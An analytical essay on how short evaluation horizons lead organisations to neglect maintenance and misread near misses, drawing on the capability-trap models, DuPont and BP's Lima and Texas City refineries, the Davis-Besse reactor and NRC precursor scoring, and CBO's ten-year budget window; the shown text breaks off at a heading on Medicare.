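A refinery's pumps last much longer than a version of a chatbot, so a company has years to see what happens when it neglects them, but managers often still draw the wrong conclusion. Repenning and Sterman used more than a dozen case studies, in industries such as chemicals, oil and cars, to explain how companies fall into the capability trap, a cycle of maintenance cuts and declining reliability.

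### Four loops

In their account, a plant's output depends on how many hours people work and on the plant's capability, which is how much each hour produces. Good machines, trained staff and sound procedures add to capability. Capability builds up slowly and wears away without regular attention. If everyone works 20% more hours, output might rise by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts. Removing the cause of a recurring fault makes every later hour more productive.

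When a plant misses its target, managers can get people to work harder through overtime, tighter targets or more frequent progress reviews, which raises output almost at once. They can also get people to work smarter by giving them time for maintenance, training and finding the causes of faults. This takes longer to raise output, a few months for simple machines and several years for something as complicated as product development, and some attempts fail. Repenning and Sterman draw working harder and working smarter as balancing loops, because each reduces the shortfall that prompted it.

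Another balancing loop, shortcuts, begins when people have no spare hours left and skip maintenance to meet the target. This works too, because a neglected machine usually keeps running for a while.

The remaining loop, reinvestment, reinforces a plant's existing trend. When breakdowns are few, mechanics have time for planned maintenance, which prevents further breakdowns. When there are many, mechanics spend their days on emergency repairs, and planned maintenance falls further behind. Repenning and Sterman illustrate this with the cost-cutting in chemical plants after the 1973 oil crisis. Maintenance managers had to repair essential equipment, so they cut spending on planned work. As breakdowns increased, operators who were already behind became less willing to stop a working machine for servicing.

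### Better before worse, and worse before better

Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014), in *Making the Numbers?*, put the idea into equations. Let *C* be capability, *h* the hours of effort available, and *u* the share of those hours that people spend on production. The rest goes to maintaining and improving capability. Then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \rho\,(1-u)\,h - \frac{C}{\tau}, \qquad R = (1+S)\,(uh)^{\beta}\,C^{\,1-\beta}$$

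Capability grows with the hours spent on it, at a productivity of *ρ*, and wears away over an average lifetime *τ*. Revenue *R* depends on production effort, with weight *β*, and on capability. *S* is an outside shock, such as a fall in demand, and is zero in normal times. Long-run revenue is highest when the share of effort spent on production equals *β*, which is one half in the simulations.

Suppose capability lasts a year on average. One plant has been spending half its effort on production and raises that to 80%. Another has spent 80% on production for years and goes back to 50%. The equations give the following revenues, as a percentage of the best long-run level.

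| Time | Plant that cuts maintenance | Plant that restores maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 80 |
| Immediately after | 126 | 63 |
| Six months | 111 | 80 |
| One year | 100 | 88 |
| Two years | 88 | 96 |
| Eventually | 80 | 100 |

Cutting maintenance raises revenue for almost a year. Cumulative revenue stays ahead for about two years and four months, so a manager who made the cut and left after two years would have an excellent record. Restoring maintenance immediately lowers revenue by a fifth, and the plant needs about 14 months to make up the loss. Reviewers who looked at only one year of results would therefore approve the cut and reject the restoration, although the restored plant ends up earning 25% more than before.

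### How managers learn the wrong lesson

Repenning and Sterman argue that years of experience with this pattern often teach managers the opposite lesson. Suppose a plant needs six more hours of productive work per person each week, and its managers pressure workers because they think people are slacking. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and credit it all to harder work, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure threefold.

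The apparent success also confirms managers' suspicion that people were idle. When capability declines months later, output falls and the managers conclude that people are slacking again. Workers make the mistake harder to correct by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meetings the "liars' club", because everyone overstated progress and hoped someone else's problems would come to light first. Companies also promoted people who rescued troubled projects, and these people then favoured others like themselves.

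A longer review would include the later fall in output, but managers could still blame the workers for it. To correct this mistake, they would also need a record of the skipped maintenance.

### DuPont's chemical plants

In 1991 the chemical company DuPont compared its maintenance with that of the best firms in its industry. It was spending 10–30% more per dollar of plant value, yet its plants were running for 10–15% less of the time. A team under Winston Ledet, a manager, built a computer model and concluded that the company was doing too little planned maintenance and too many emergency repairs. Doing more planned maintenance would raise a plant's costs and downtime at first, since mechanics must stop a working machine to service it.

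The team turned its model into a role-playing game in which employees ran a plant for a few simulated years in a few hours. Players who kept cutting costs did well until faults built up. Those who invested in planned maintenance saw costs rise and output fall before both improved. By the end of 1992 about 1,200 people had taken part.

In plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of cumulative operating experience, compared with 5% in 23 similar plants that had not adopted it. After three doublings, pumps would run 40% longer between failures in the first group and 16% longer in the second. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in the plants with the programme and rose by 7% in the others. The benefits arrived within about two years, so a company could have seen them without a very long evaluation period.

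DuPont nevertheless made large staff cuts across the company, which limited the programme's growth. One member of the modelling team had predicted that as soon as problems declined, managers would move people to other work and the problems would return. Ledet took early retirement and began running the game for other companies.

### BP's refinery at Lima

One of them was British Petroleum (BP), whose refinery in Lima, Ohio, had deteriorated after cost-cutting in the 1980s. An equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer introduced the game there in 1994, and 80% of employees eventually took part in the programme. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. This would have counted as a failure in a half-yearly review, but the managers had seen the same thing happen in the game and carried on.

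The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by three-quarters. Repenning and Sterman value all the improvements at $43 million a year and their cost at $320,000 a year. (Their table gives the ratio as 143 to 1, but these figures work out to about 134 to 1.) In 1996 BP had announced that it would close the Lima refinery because it could not find a buyer at a satisfactory price. In 1998 another company agreed to buy it for $215 million.

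One Lima team stopped the refinery from burning off surplus butane. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. The saving repaid the cost in little more than a day, so it would have shown up in even a weekly review, and short review periods can't explain the delay. The employees hadn't acted sooner because they had come to believe that they had no time for improvements and could not make a difference.

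### Limits of the comparisons

Neither case proves that the programme caused all of these gains. The programme depended on willing participants, so the DuPont plants that joined probably had more energetic managers, who might have improved maintenance without it. Plants that join in an unusually bad year also tend to improve afterwards by chance. An experiment that assigned plants to the programme at random would have dealt with both problems.

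Lima had no comparison group. The count of pump failures starts in 1991, three years before the programme, so some of the improvement may predate it. The threat of closure also gave everyone who stayed a strong reason to make the refinery work. The results come from conference talks about the programme and from one of the speakers. Repenning and Sterman chose DuPont and Lima as examples of organisations that escaped the trap, and they say few do. A later paper, *The Capability Trap*, suggests that mass transit, foster care and health care suffer from the same cycle, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

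The comparisons are most convincing on pump reliability, because at a refinery with 640 pump failures a year, an improvement would be visible within months. They are much weaker evidence on whether the same maintenance prevents rare explosions.

### The explosion at Texas City

BP acquired a much larger refinery, in Texas City, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting one of its units pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. A gauge showed the level falling when it was rising, and an alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack that was open to the air, and formed a cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 15 people in or near temporary trailers and injured another 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), put the financial losses at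 more than $1.5 billion.

Amoco had cut maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery by 41% between 1992 and 1999. After the merger, BP's chief executive told its businesses to cut cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. Texas City came close to the target by cutting inspection and maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills. The head of another BP refinery considered the target unsafe and refused to meet it in full. In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and Texas City's manager persuaded them to restore less than half of it.

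Texas City showed the signs of a capability trap. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003–2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity, yet it ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for equipment availability. DuPont's team had seen the same combination of high spending and poor reliability as a reason to do more planned maintenance, but Texas City's managers set a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%.

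### An injury rate that hid the danger

Personal safety at a refinery concerns accidents such as falls and car crashes, while process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions. Of the two, BP mainly rewarded its staff for personal safety. In the Texas City refinery's bonus scheme, cost targets counted for 50% and safety for 10%. The only safety measure in the scheme in 2003–2004 was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths. BP still raised the site's bonuses after three people died there in 2004.

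The refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate in July 2004. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, its manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance might again be the best ever. But leaks and other releases had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the accident under former Secretary of State James Baker. BP's senior executives believed that falling injury rates meant the refineries were controlling their major hazards, but they had no evidence that injury rates predicted the risk of an explosion.

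BP had good reason to work on personal safety, since driving accidents caused 70% of its workforce deaths in 2003. The panel criticised it only for neglecting process safety, which requires different work. A campaign for safer driving does not repair the level gauge on a tower. Injuries are also common enough to count every month, so reducing them appeals to a manager who needs quick results.

The panel wanted BP to make more use of leading indicators, which change before failures happen, alongside lagging indicators, which count failures afterward. Leading indicators can also mislead. BP's Texas City refinery reported 8,050 overdue inspections in 2000 and 1,788 in 2004, though the early figures lack a full breakdown by type of equipment. Someone who looked only at these totals might have thought the refinery was becoming safer. The completion rate for process-safety tasks was a better warning,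 falling from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process-safety manager said the decline followed the measure's removal from the bonus formula in 2003.

Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 reported that managers paid close attention to individual safety because it counted for or against them immediately. Saving money on equipment was more acceptable because the consequences might come "later, on someone else's watch". Texas City had eight plant managers in six years, an average of nine months each. In the example above, a manager who cut maintenance and left after nine months would have seen only the gains.

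### The value of a missing flare

The stack at Texas City had no flare, a device that burns escaping gas before it can form an explosive cloud. Amoco and BP had considered replacing such stacks several times. In 1993 Amoco turned down a $400 million project that would have removed them throughout the refinery and rebuilt its sewers. In 2002 engineers planning a flare for a nearby unit asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve the stack's unit as well. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery's manager chose to "bank the savings". The full connection would have cost more than that and required a larger drum to catch escaping liquid.

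Another project that year could have replaced the stacks, but its estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million. Managers reduced it to the work needed to comply with limits on benzene waste. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the project did not take safety into account. Because the calculation left out explosions, a longer review period would not have changed the result.

BP could have made a rough estimate of the benefit. An $89 million project would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1.5 billion accident by about six percentage points over its life, before discounting and without separately valuing the lives saved. The $400 million project would have needed a reduction of 27 points, though it had other benefits. The $1.5 billion figure would have been harder to choose before the accident, but the refinery had some evidence for estimating the probability. The unit's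 vent system had already been involved in eight incidents, of which the refinery investigated only two as safety incidents.

### Short reviews and other causes

Annual bonuses and short managerial careers gave people at Texas City reasons to neglect maintenance, but BP also had a longer view. In 2002 it reviewed the previous decade and linked the refinery's poor condition to reduced maintenance spending. By August 2004, process accidents had cost the refinery $136 million that year, so even a one-year review would have included large losses from poor maintenance. In its safety plan for 2005, the refinery warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

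Horizon bias may help to explain the cuts of the 1990s and 1999, but it is a weaker explanation for the 2004 cuts. BP's strategy was to limit investment in refining because the business was volatile. Its executives thought Texas City used too much capital for the profit it made, even though it earned more than $1 billion in 2004, the most of any BP refinery. They had also considered intervening further at Texas City, but did not because the injury rate was falling.

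Investigators also disagreed about how much the cuts contributed to the accident. A BP spokesman said the company's own inquiry had not identified budget decisions as a root cause, according to *CSB*, an EHS Today report. The Baker panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, though it found that BP had not always provided adequate resources. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board regarded cost-cutting as a major cause. The cuts had reduced the central training staff from 28 to eight, and workers were probably exhausted after 29 or more consecutive days of 12-hour shifts. But more money for maintenance would not necessarily have changed managers' decisions to restart the unit with a gauge they knew was faulty and to allow trailers within 121 feet of the vent system.

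In the panel's 2006 survey of BP's five American refineries, 39% of maintenance technicians at Texas City disagreed that process safety was a long-term commitment uncompromised by short-term financial goals. At the Toledo refinery in Ohio, 56% disagreed, though the group had fewer than 25 technicians. Workers' doubts about management were therefore no guide to which refinery would explode first. Toledo had a fatal fire years later, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

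### The tipping threshold

Many companies cut maintenance and training in a bad quarter without much harm. Rahmandad and colleagues built their model to explain why. They assume that managers move effort into production when revenue falls below investors' expectations. The parameter *γ* measures how strongly managers react. When *γ* is zero, they ignore the shortfall and maintain capability. When *γ* is at its maximum, which is 2 if *β* is one half, they move enough effort to make up the whole shortfall for as long as they can.

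If *γ* is 1 or less, capability always recovers after a shock. Above 1, the outcome depends on how far it has fallen. Let *c* be capability as a fraction of its best level. With *β* equal to one half and no further shocks, the model's equations reduce to

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(2 - c^{-(\gamma-1)} - c\right)$$

as long as some effort still goes to maintenance. If *γ* is 1.5, capability is stable at *c* = 1, and the tipping threshold is at *c* = 0.38. A plant that falls to half its best capability will recover. One that falls to a third will not, because low revenue leads its managers to take still more time from maintenance, and capability declines towards zero. If *γ* is 1.8, the threshold is 0.78, and a plant that loses just a quarter of its capability is already in decline.

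In one pair of simulations with *γ* at 1.5, a firm recovered from a temporary shock that cut revenue by 25% but collapsed after a 30% shock. Firms that smoothed their earnings and stayed above the threshold had almost as much total revenue as firms that protected capability, and their revenue was steadier, so investors would probably have preferred them. This limits how far one can blame quarterly targets for weak companies, because a few months of reduced maintenance may be a reasonable response to a bad quarter for a firm in good condition.

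Success encourages deeper cuts. A manager cancels some training in a mild downturn, meets her target and receives praise. In the next downturn she cuts maintenance as well, but she can't tell from experience where the threshold is. Other firms' records can mislead her too. Rahmandad and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of demand volatility and managers' reactions. With volatile demand and strong smoothing, most firms failed. The survivors were disproportionately those that had been lucky with demand, but their smooth earnings and above-average returns made them look like good examples to follow.

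The model assumes that managers never change how they react, though Rahmandad and colleagues accept that many real managers would eventually notice the decline. The model also leaves out accidents, because in it lower capability only reduces revenue. At Texas City, the equipment deteriorated while profits reached a record. A plant can therefore become dangerous without a fall in revenue that managers would notice.

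### Evidence on quarterly earnings

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed chief executives and finance chiefs in a study published in 2005. Rahmandad and colleagues report that 78% were willing to give up some long-term value for smoother earnings. This is good evidence that the pressure affects managers' choices, but the percentage does not show how much value they would give up, or whether they would do so at the expense of safety.

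Studies of company accounts disagree about the consequences. Bhojraj and colleagues found that firms that manipulated their earnings to just beat forecasts saw their share prices rise at first but later earned lower returns on their assets. Gunny found that firms that raised their income by cutting research or overheads later earned higher returns. Bartov and colleagues found that firms that met or beat analysts' expectations often reported better operating profits. Rahmandad and colleagues conclude that most large studies associate meeting targets with better performance. They add that investors put less short-term pressure on managers in Germany and Japan, yet there is no systematic evidence that companies there do better than British or American ones.

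Some of the favourable results may arise because well-run firms meet forecasts more easily, or because firms that cut spending too deeply have disappeared from the data. Profits are also a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster. Texas City would have ranked as BP's most successful refinery in a study of profits that ended in 2004, the year before the explosion there.

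## The Davis-Besse reactor and the reading of near misses

Unlike Texas City, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio avoided an accident. Its reactor ran normally until the owner, FirstEnergy, shut it down for inspection in February 2002. In early March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the vessel head, the reactor's six-inch-thick steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at the bottom of the hole, and it was already bulging. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had wanted the inspection done by the end of 2001 but had agreed to wait.

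Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the reactor's lid, and the water inside the reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A crack running around a nozzle can weaken it until the pressure shoots it out, leaving a hole that lets the cooling water escape. A crack running along a nozzle is less likely to eject it, but can let acid leak onto the lid. In 2001 the NRC was worried about ejected nozzles.

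### Seven more weeks

The NRC's concern began with cracked nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. In August 2001 it asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, when it planned to shut Davis-Besse down for refuelling anyway. It told the NRC that stopping earlier could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

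*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an inquiry by GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives the most detailed account of what followed. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September the NRC's staff concluded that the plant failed four of the five safety principles they were applying. In November they sent the commissioners a draft order to shut it down. They then told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary.

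The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February and, until then, to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff did think a dedicated operator would reduce the risk, but after approving the delay they learned that the operator would also have regular duties.

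The NRC's risk estimate had two parts. Its staff put the chance that a nozzle would fail and let the cooling water escape at 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy put the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core at 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these gave a 1-in-18,500 chance of core damage a year, which the NRC converted to 1 in 200,000 for the seven weeks. (A simple proportion gives about 1 in 140,000.)

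NRC officials told GAO that this was acceptable because the situation was temporary. The short period made the risk look small, but the estimate was still ten times the limit of 1 in 2 million suggested in the agency's guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's technical requirements. The yearly figure was also more than five times the level at which the NRC would normally refuse a permanent change.

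The December deadline was hard to defend because the staff had chosen it for convenience, to give plants five months to plan. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported that staff could not explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. One more day adds almost nothing to the risk, so a regulator who considers each extension separately can always find a reason to grant another.

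### The owner's finances

The Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the delay "in large part". The NRC's chairman rejected this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), writing on behalf of all the commissioners that the agency considered costs only once it was satisfied about safety. He noted that the relevant staff had agreed unanimously that nozzle cracks posed no significant safety concern before 16 February. GAO found no records to support or refute either account, partly because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision.

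A rough calculation suggests that the staff could have approved the delay without favouring the company. If an early inspection had kept a 900-megawatt reactor offline for three extra weeks, the lost electricity would have been worth about $14 million at an assumed $30 per megawatt-hour. At the estimated 1-in-200,000 chance of core damage, avoiding the risk would have been worth that much only if an accident would cost nearly $3 trillion. Anyone who believed the risk estimate would have had good reason to wait, but it did not account for corrosion by the acid.

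### A danger six to nine years away

The NRC had already concluded, in an internal memo of December 1994, that water leaking through a cracked nozzle could corrode the vessel head. Some analyses indicated that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength, so the agency decided that cracking was not a short-term safety issue. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had been leaking for six to eight years when workers found the hole. The 1994 forecast was therefore about right, but the NRC had still not acted on it when that period ended.

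FirstEnergy's decision to put off changes that would have made the lid easier to inspect is a clearer case of horizon bias than the seven-week delay. It postponed them for more than a decade, mainly because of their cost. Workers had to inspect the lid through small openings called "mouse-holes", and during shutdowns the restart schedule determined how much acid residue they could remove. France, by contrast, required extensive inspections of the nozzles at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the most vulnerable lids before anyone had found cracks in them. These precautions suggest that taking a longer view was practical, though they don't prove that it was worth the cost.

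By 2001 the NRC's staff seem to have stopped considering corrosion. They thought leaking water would flash into steam and leave a harmless dry residue. GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, said the staff should have expected some of the acid in the water to stay wet and attack the steel. A longer review period would not have corrected this omission, any more than it would have at Texas City.

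The NRC later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, and the company paid $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The plant stayed shut until March 2004. At the same assumed price, a 900-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time would have produced more than $400 million worth of electricity in those two years, so the fines were probably a small part of the total cost.

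If the acid had been corroding the metal for years, little of this cost was due to the seven-week delay, since an inspection in December would have found much the same hole. But in an analysis that the NRC learned of in 2007, the consultants Exponent concluded that the large hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, the delay mattered much more. However, FirstEnergy had commissioned the analysis for an arbitration with its insurer over money, and it contradicted the company's own earlier investigation.

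### Scoring an accident that did not happen

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each such event came to disaster. An accident precursor is a recorded event or fault to which analysts assign a probability that it would have led to a serious accident. They treat what happened as certain and identify the protections that remained. They then estimate the probability that each would have failed and multiply these probabilities along every path to core damage:

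$$P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event}) \approx \sum_{j} \prod_{i} q_{ij}$$

Here *q* is the probability that protection *i* fails on path *j*, given the event and the failures before it.

Suppose a reactor loses its main supply of cooling water. The backup pumps would fail 1 time in 100, and if they did, operators would fail to cool the core by another route 1 time in 20. The event scores 1 in 2,000, even if the pumps worked that day. If one pump had been under repair, so that the backup would fail 1 time in 10, the same event would score 1 in 200.

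The NRC sets the minimum score for such events at 1 in a million, or higher at some plants, to exclude routine shutdowns. It calls an event that scores 1 in 1,000 or more a significant precursor.

No event had yet started an accident at Davis-Besse, so the analysts also had to estimate the chance that one would. They compared the probability of core damage during the year before the discovery with its normal value. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) also covers two other faults found while the plant was shut. After a leak, the emergency cooling system eventually has to reuse water collected in a sump at the bottom of the building. Loose paint and debris could have blocked the sump's screen, and debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

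The most dangerous path began with a large break in the lid. The analysts put its rate at 3 in a million per hour, or 2.6% over the year. They gave the sump a 20% chance of failing after such a break, and the cooling system an 80% chance of not coping if it did. The path therefore contributed

$$3.0\times10^{-6} \times 8{,}760 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.0042$$

Other paths brought the total to 0.0062. After subtracting the normal risk of about 0.00006, the analysts assigned Davis-Besse a score of 0.006, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

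They also ran the model with fewer faults and for a shorter time:

| What the analysts counted | Added chance of core damage, per million |
|---|---|
| Ejected nozzles only, six weeks | 6 |
| Ejected nozzles only, one year | 50 |
| Corroded head, with the sump and pumps working normally, one year | 600 |
| Corroded head, sump and pump faults together, one year | 6,000 |

Extending the period from six weeks to a year multiplies the risk by about nine. Including the corrosion and the other two faults multiplies it by another 120. The 2001 estimate was low mainly because it left out these faults, and to a lesser extent because it covered a short period.

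The later score also changes the calculation about waiting, because a risk of 0.006 spread evenly over the year comes to about 1 in 1,300 for the seven weeks. At that risk, a $14 million inspection would pay for itself if core damage cost $18 billion or more. A large release of radiation could plausibly cost that much, though core damage might not if the containment building kept the radiation inside.

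### Precursors in a yearly review

FirstEnergy's accounts for 2001 would have shown no loss from the hole. If core damage would have cost $10 billion, a score of 0.006 represents an expected loss of $60 million, which a reviewer could compare with that year's spending on inspections. The NRC did not convert the score into dollars, but it used such scores to judge its own performance. Its target was at most one significant precursor a year, which it lowered to zero for fiscal years 2005 and 2006.

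The programme still reports annually. In 2024 analysts screened 165 reports from plant operators and studied 24 of them as potential precursors, according to Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. Both numbers were close to historical lows. (A similar count for AI incidents belongs with the methods for valuing averted failures, discussed later.)

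The NRC did not complete its analysis of Davis-Besse until 31 January 2005, almost three years after the discovery and ten months after the plant had restarted, so the score came too late for the review that most needed it. Simpler events presumably take less time to analyze, but a yearly review needs at least a provisional score within the year.

### How far to trust the score

The score depends heavily on judgement. Experts gave opinions on how large the hole might have been a year earlier and how long it had been growing, and the analysts turned these into probabilities of a break. For the chance that debris would plug the sump, they took the geometric mean of two plausible values, 10% and 40%, which is 20%. Earlier risk studies had used much lower probabilities. One from 1975 put the chance at one in a million, without much explanation, and a 1989 study used 5 in 100,000.

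The analysts changed their assumptions one at a time rather than calculating a formal margin of error. In the runs that combined the corroded head with at least one of the other faults, the result ranged from 0.002 to 0.04. The exact value of 0.006 therefore deserves little confidence, but all of these runs put Davis-Besse above the threshold for a significant precursor. With the corroded head alone, three of four runs fell below the threshold.

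The uncertainty was even greater before the discovery. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, published staff notes from November 2001 in which the added yearly risk ranged from about 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 7,700. The later score was more than 40 times the highest risk in that range.

Critics can also object that no model includes faults nobody has thought of. The programme partly avoids this problem because it starts from real events. Once workers had found the hole, the analysts had to add it to their model, whether or not anyone had predicted it. But they can't score a fault until someone finds it. Acid was probably eating into the lid throughout the late 1990s, and a count of precursors for those years would have shown nothing wrong with it. A low count can mean that plants are safe or that inspectors are missing faults. The NRC inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered FirstEnergy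 a good performer.

Analysts face further difficulties if they add up a year's scores and divide by the number of reactors to estimate the industry's average risk of core damage. An early NRC report on events in 1980 and 1981 did estimate an industry average from precursors. But one event can dominate the total, as Davis-Besse would outweigh 6,000 events that each scored one in a million. Some faults would also count twice if analysts added the total to a risk model's estimate, because the model's failure rates already reflect past breakdowns.

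Scoring related faults separately can have the opposite effect. Scored separately, the corroded head added 600 in a million to the yearly risk, the sump problem about 1 in a million and the pump problem about 3 in a million, for a total of 604. Scored together, the three added 6,000 in a million, because the head made a leak likely and the other faults made it hard to survive. Analysts can avoid this error by modelling simultaneous faults together, as they did here. The programme's stated aims are also more modest than predicting the next accident. They include following trends in risk and providing a partial check on the accident scenarios in other risk studies.

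### How people judge near misses

People can take a near miss as evidence that a system almost failed or that it held. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested which conclusion people tend to draw. In their first experiment, students and NASA staff judged a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants judged the manager after a near miss much as they did after a success, and more favourably than after a failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

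In the second experiment, participants made their own choices. All of them saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that near misses lower the felt risk. This would explain how someone can know the odds and still take more risk after a few near misses.

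In real life the odds of failure are usually uncertain, and a near miss is often a reason to raise one's estimate of them. The reviewer described earlier thought it equally likely that a firm ran a 4% yearly risk of failure or none. If a dangerous firm also has a 20% chance of a near miss each year, and a safe firm a 2% chance, then a year with a near miss but no failure should raise her probability that the firm is dangerous from 50% to 91%. If she records it only as a year without a failure, the probability falls to 49%.

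Later experiments showed that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied hazards such as hurricanes. It found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) found the same contrast and examined what leads people to each interpretation.

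Dillon and Tinsley took part in all three studies, so the later two extend the original finding but are not independent replications. The participants also judged imaginary situations, where a wrong answer had little consequence for them. Some participants were NASA staff, which makes it less likely that only inexperienced people make the mistake, but the experiments can't show how often it causes accidents. Tinsley also blames dysfunctional leadership for some organisations' failures to learn from near misses.

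The experiments may help explain the years before the discovery at Davis-Besse. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 1999 workers had to clean acid and corrosion deposits off the air coolers in the reactor building nine times, after several years when the coolers had needed no cleaning. FirstEnergy thought that the coolers themselves were rusting. It later admitted that it had noticed each of several warning signs but had not seen what they meant together. Because each cleaning let the plant keep running, staff could have come to see the deposits as a nuisance they knew how to handle. But FirstEnergy may simply have been wrong about where the rust came from.

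Meserve also judged the decision to wait partly by how it turned out. He argued that the inspection had validated the staff's judgement, because the nozzle cracks were within the range they had predicted. But he dismissed criticism based on the hole as "Monday-morning quarterbacking", since the staff had not known about it. It is unfair to blame people for not using information they didn't have. By the same standard, the small cracks don't prove that the decision was sound, because the staff didn't know how large the cracks were either.

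The NRC did treat the hole itself as a near disaster. It required more thorough inspections and trained its inspectors to look for corrosion, and many plants then installed new vessel heads made with more crack-resistant alloys.

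## Preventive health care and the ten-year budget window

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that tells Congress what bills would cost the federal government. It has to estimate how much harm a bill would prevent before the vote, and it normally counts only the next ten years. As supporters of preventive medicine point out, this can make a programme look wasteful if its savings come in year fifteen. A bill now before the Senate would let CBO look further ahead. But most preventive services would add to medical spending over any period, so the case for them usually depends on counting improvements in health as well as money.

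### How CBO scores a bill

CBO scores a bill by estimating how it would change federal spending and revenue from a baseline, which is CBO's projection of both under current law. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes this baseline as the counterfactual for judging a new policy. For a preventive service, analysts estimate how many people the bill would affect, how total health spending would change, and how much of that change would reach the federal budget.

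CBO explained in 2020 that it uses a ten-year period because Congress's rules for enforcing its budget generally do. The period is unrelated to how diseases develop. If a bill adds to the deficit within ten years, its sponsors may have to find other savings or taxes to pay for it.

Suppose a screening programme costs $100 million a year, and each year's screening saves $300 million in treatment fifteen years later.

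| Years counted | Spending | Savings | Net effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.0 billion | $0 | −$1.0 billion |
| 20 | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 30 | $3.0 billion | $4.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |

Each dollar spent on screening eventually saves three, but the programme's total costs exceed its total savings until its 23rd year. A thirty-year total still leaves out half of the savings, because screening done in years 16 to 30 saves money only after year 30.

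In its standard cost estimates, such as *H.R. 766, Dr. Michael C. Burgess Preventive Health Savings Act* (2024), CBO looks past the tenth year only to report whether a bill would increase deficits in any of the next four decades. The estimates have no line for deficit reductions in those decades, so a bill gets no credit for distant savings even though distant costs can count against it.

Another rule can exclude even savings that arrive in the second year. CBO (2009) explained in a letter to Congressman Nathan Deal that prevention funded through annual appropriations may lower spending on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, or Medicaid, the one for people on low incomes. But scorekeepers can't credit those savings to the appropriation. Congress wanted the rule to stop members from using hoped-for savings to pay for certain spending. A longer window would not change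 this rule.

A ten-year window is long enough to capture savings from treating some slow diseases. Hepatitis C often takes 20 to 30 years to injure the liver, but CBO (2024) estimated that treating more Medicaid patients would save money within ten. In one scenario, a five-year programme that doubled the treatment rate at its peak added $4 billion to spending on tests and treatment and averted about $7 billion in spending on other care. Most of the savings came in the last five years, so a five-year score might well have shown a loss. CBO left out the cost of finding and enrolling patients, which could offset some or all of the net savings. The ten-year limit also excluded many of the savings from treating patients at an early stage of the disease.

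### Medicare and the obesity drugs

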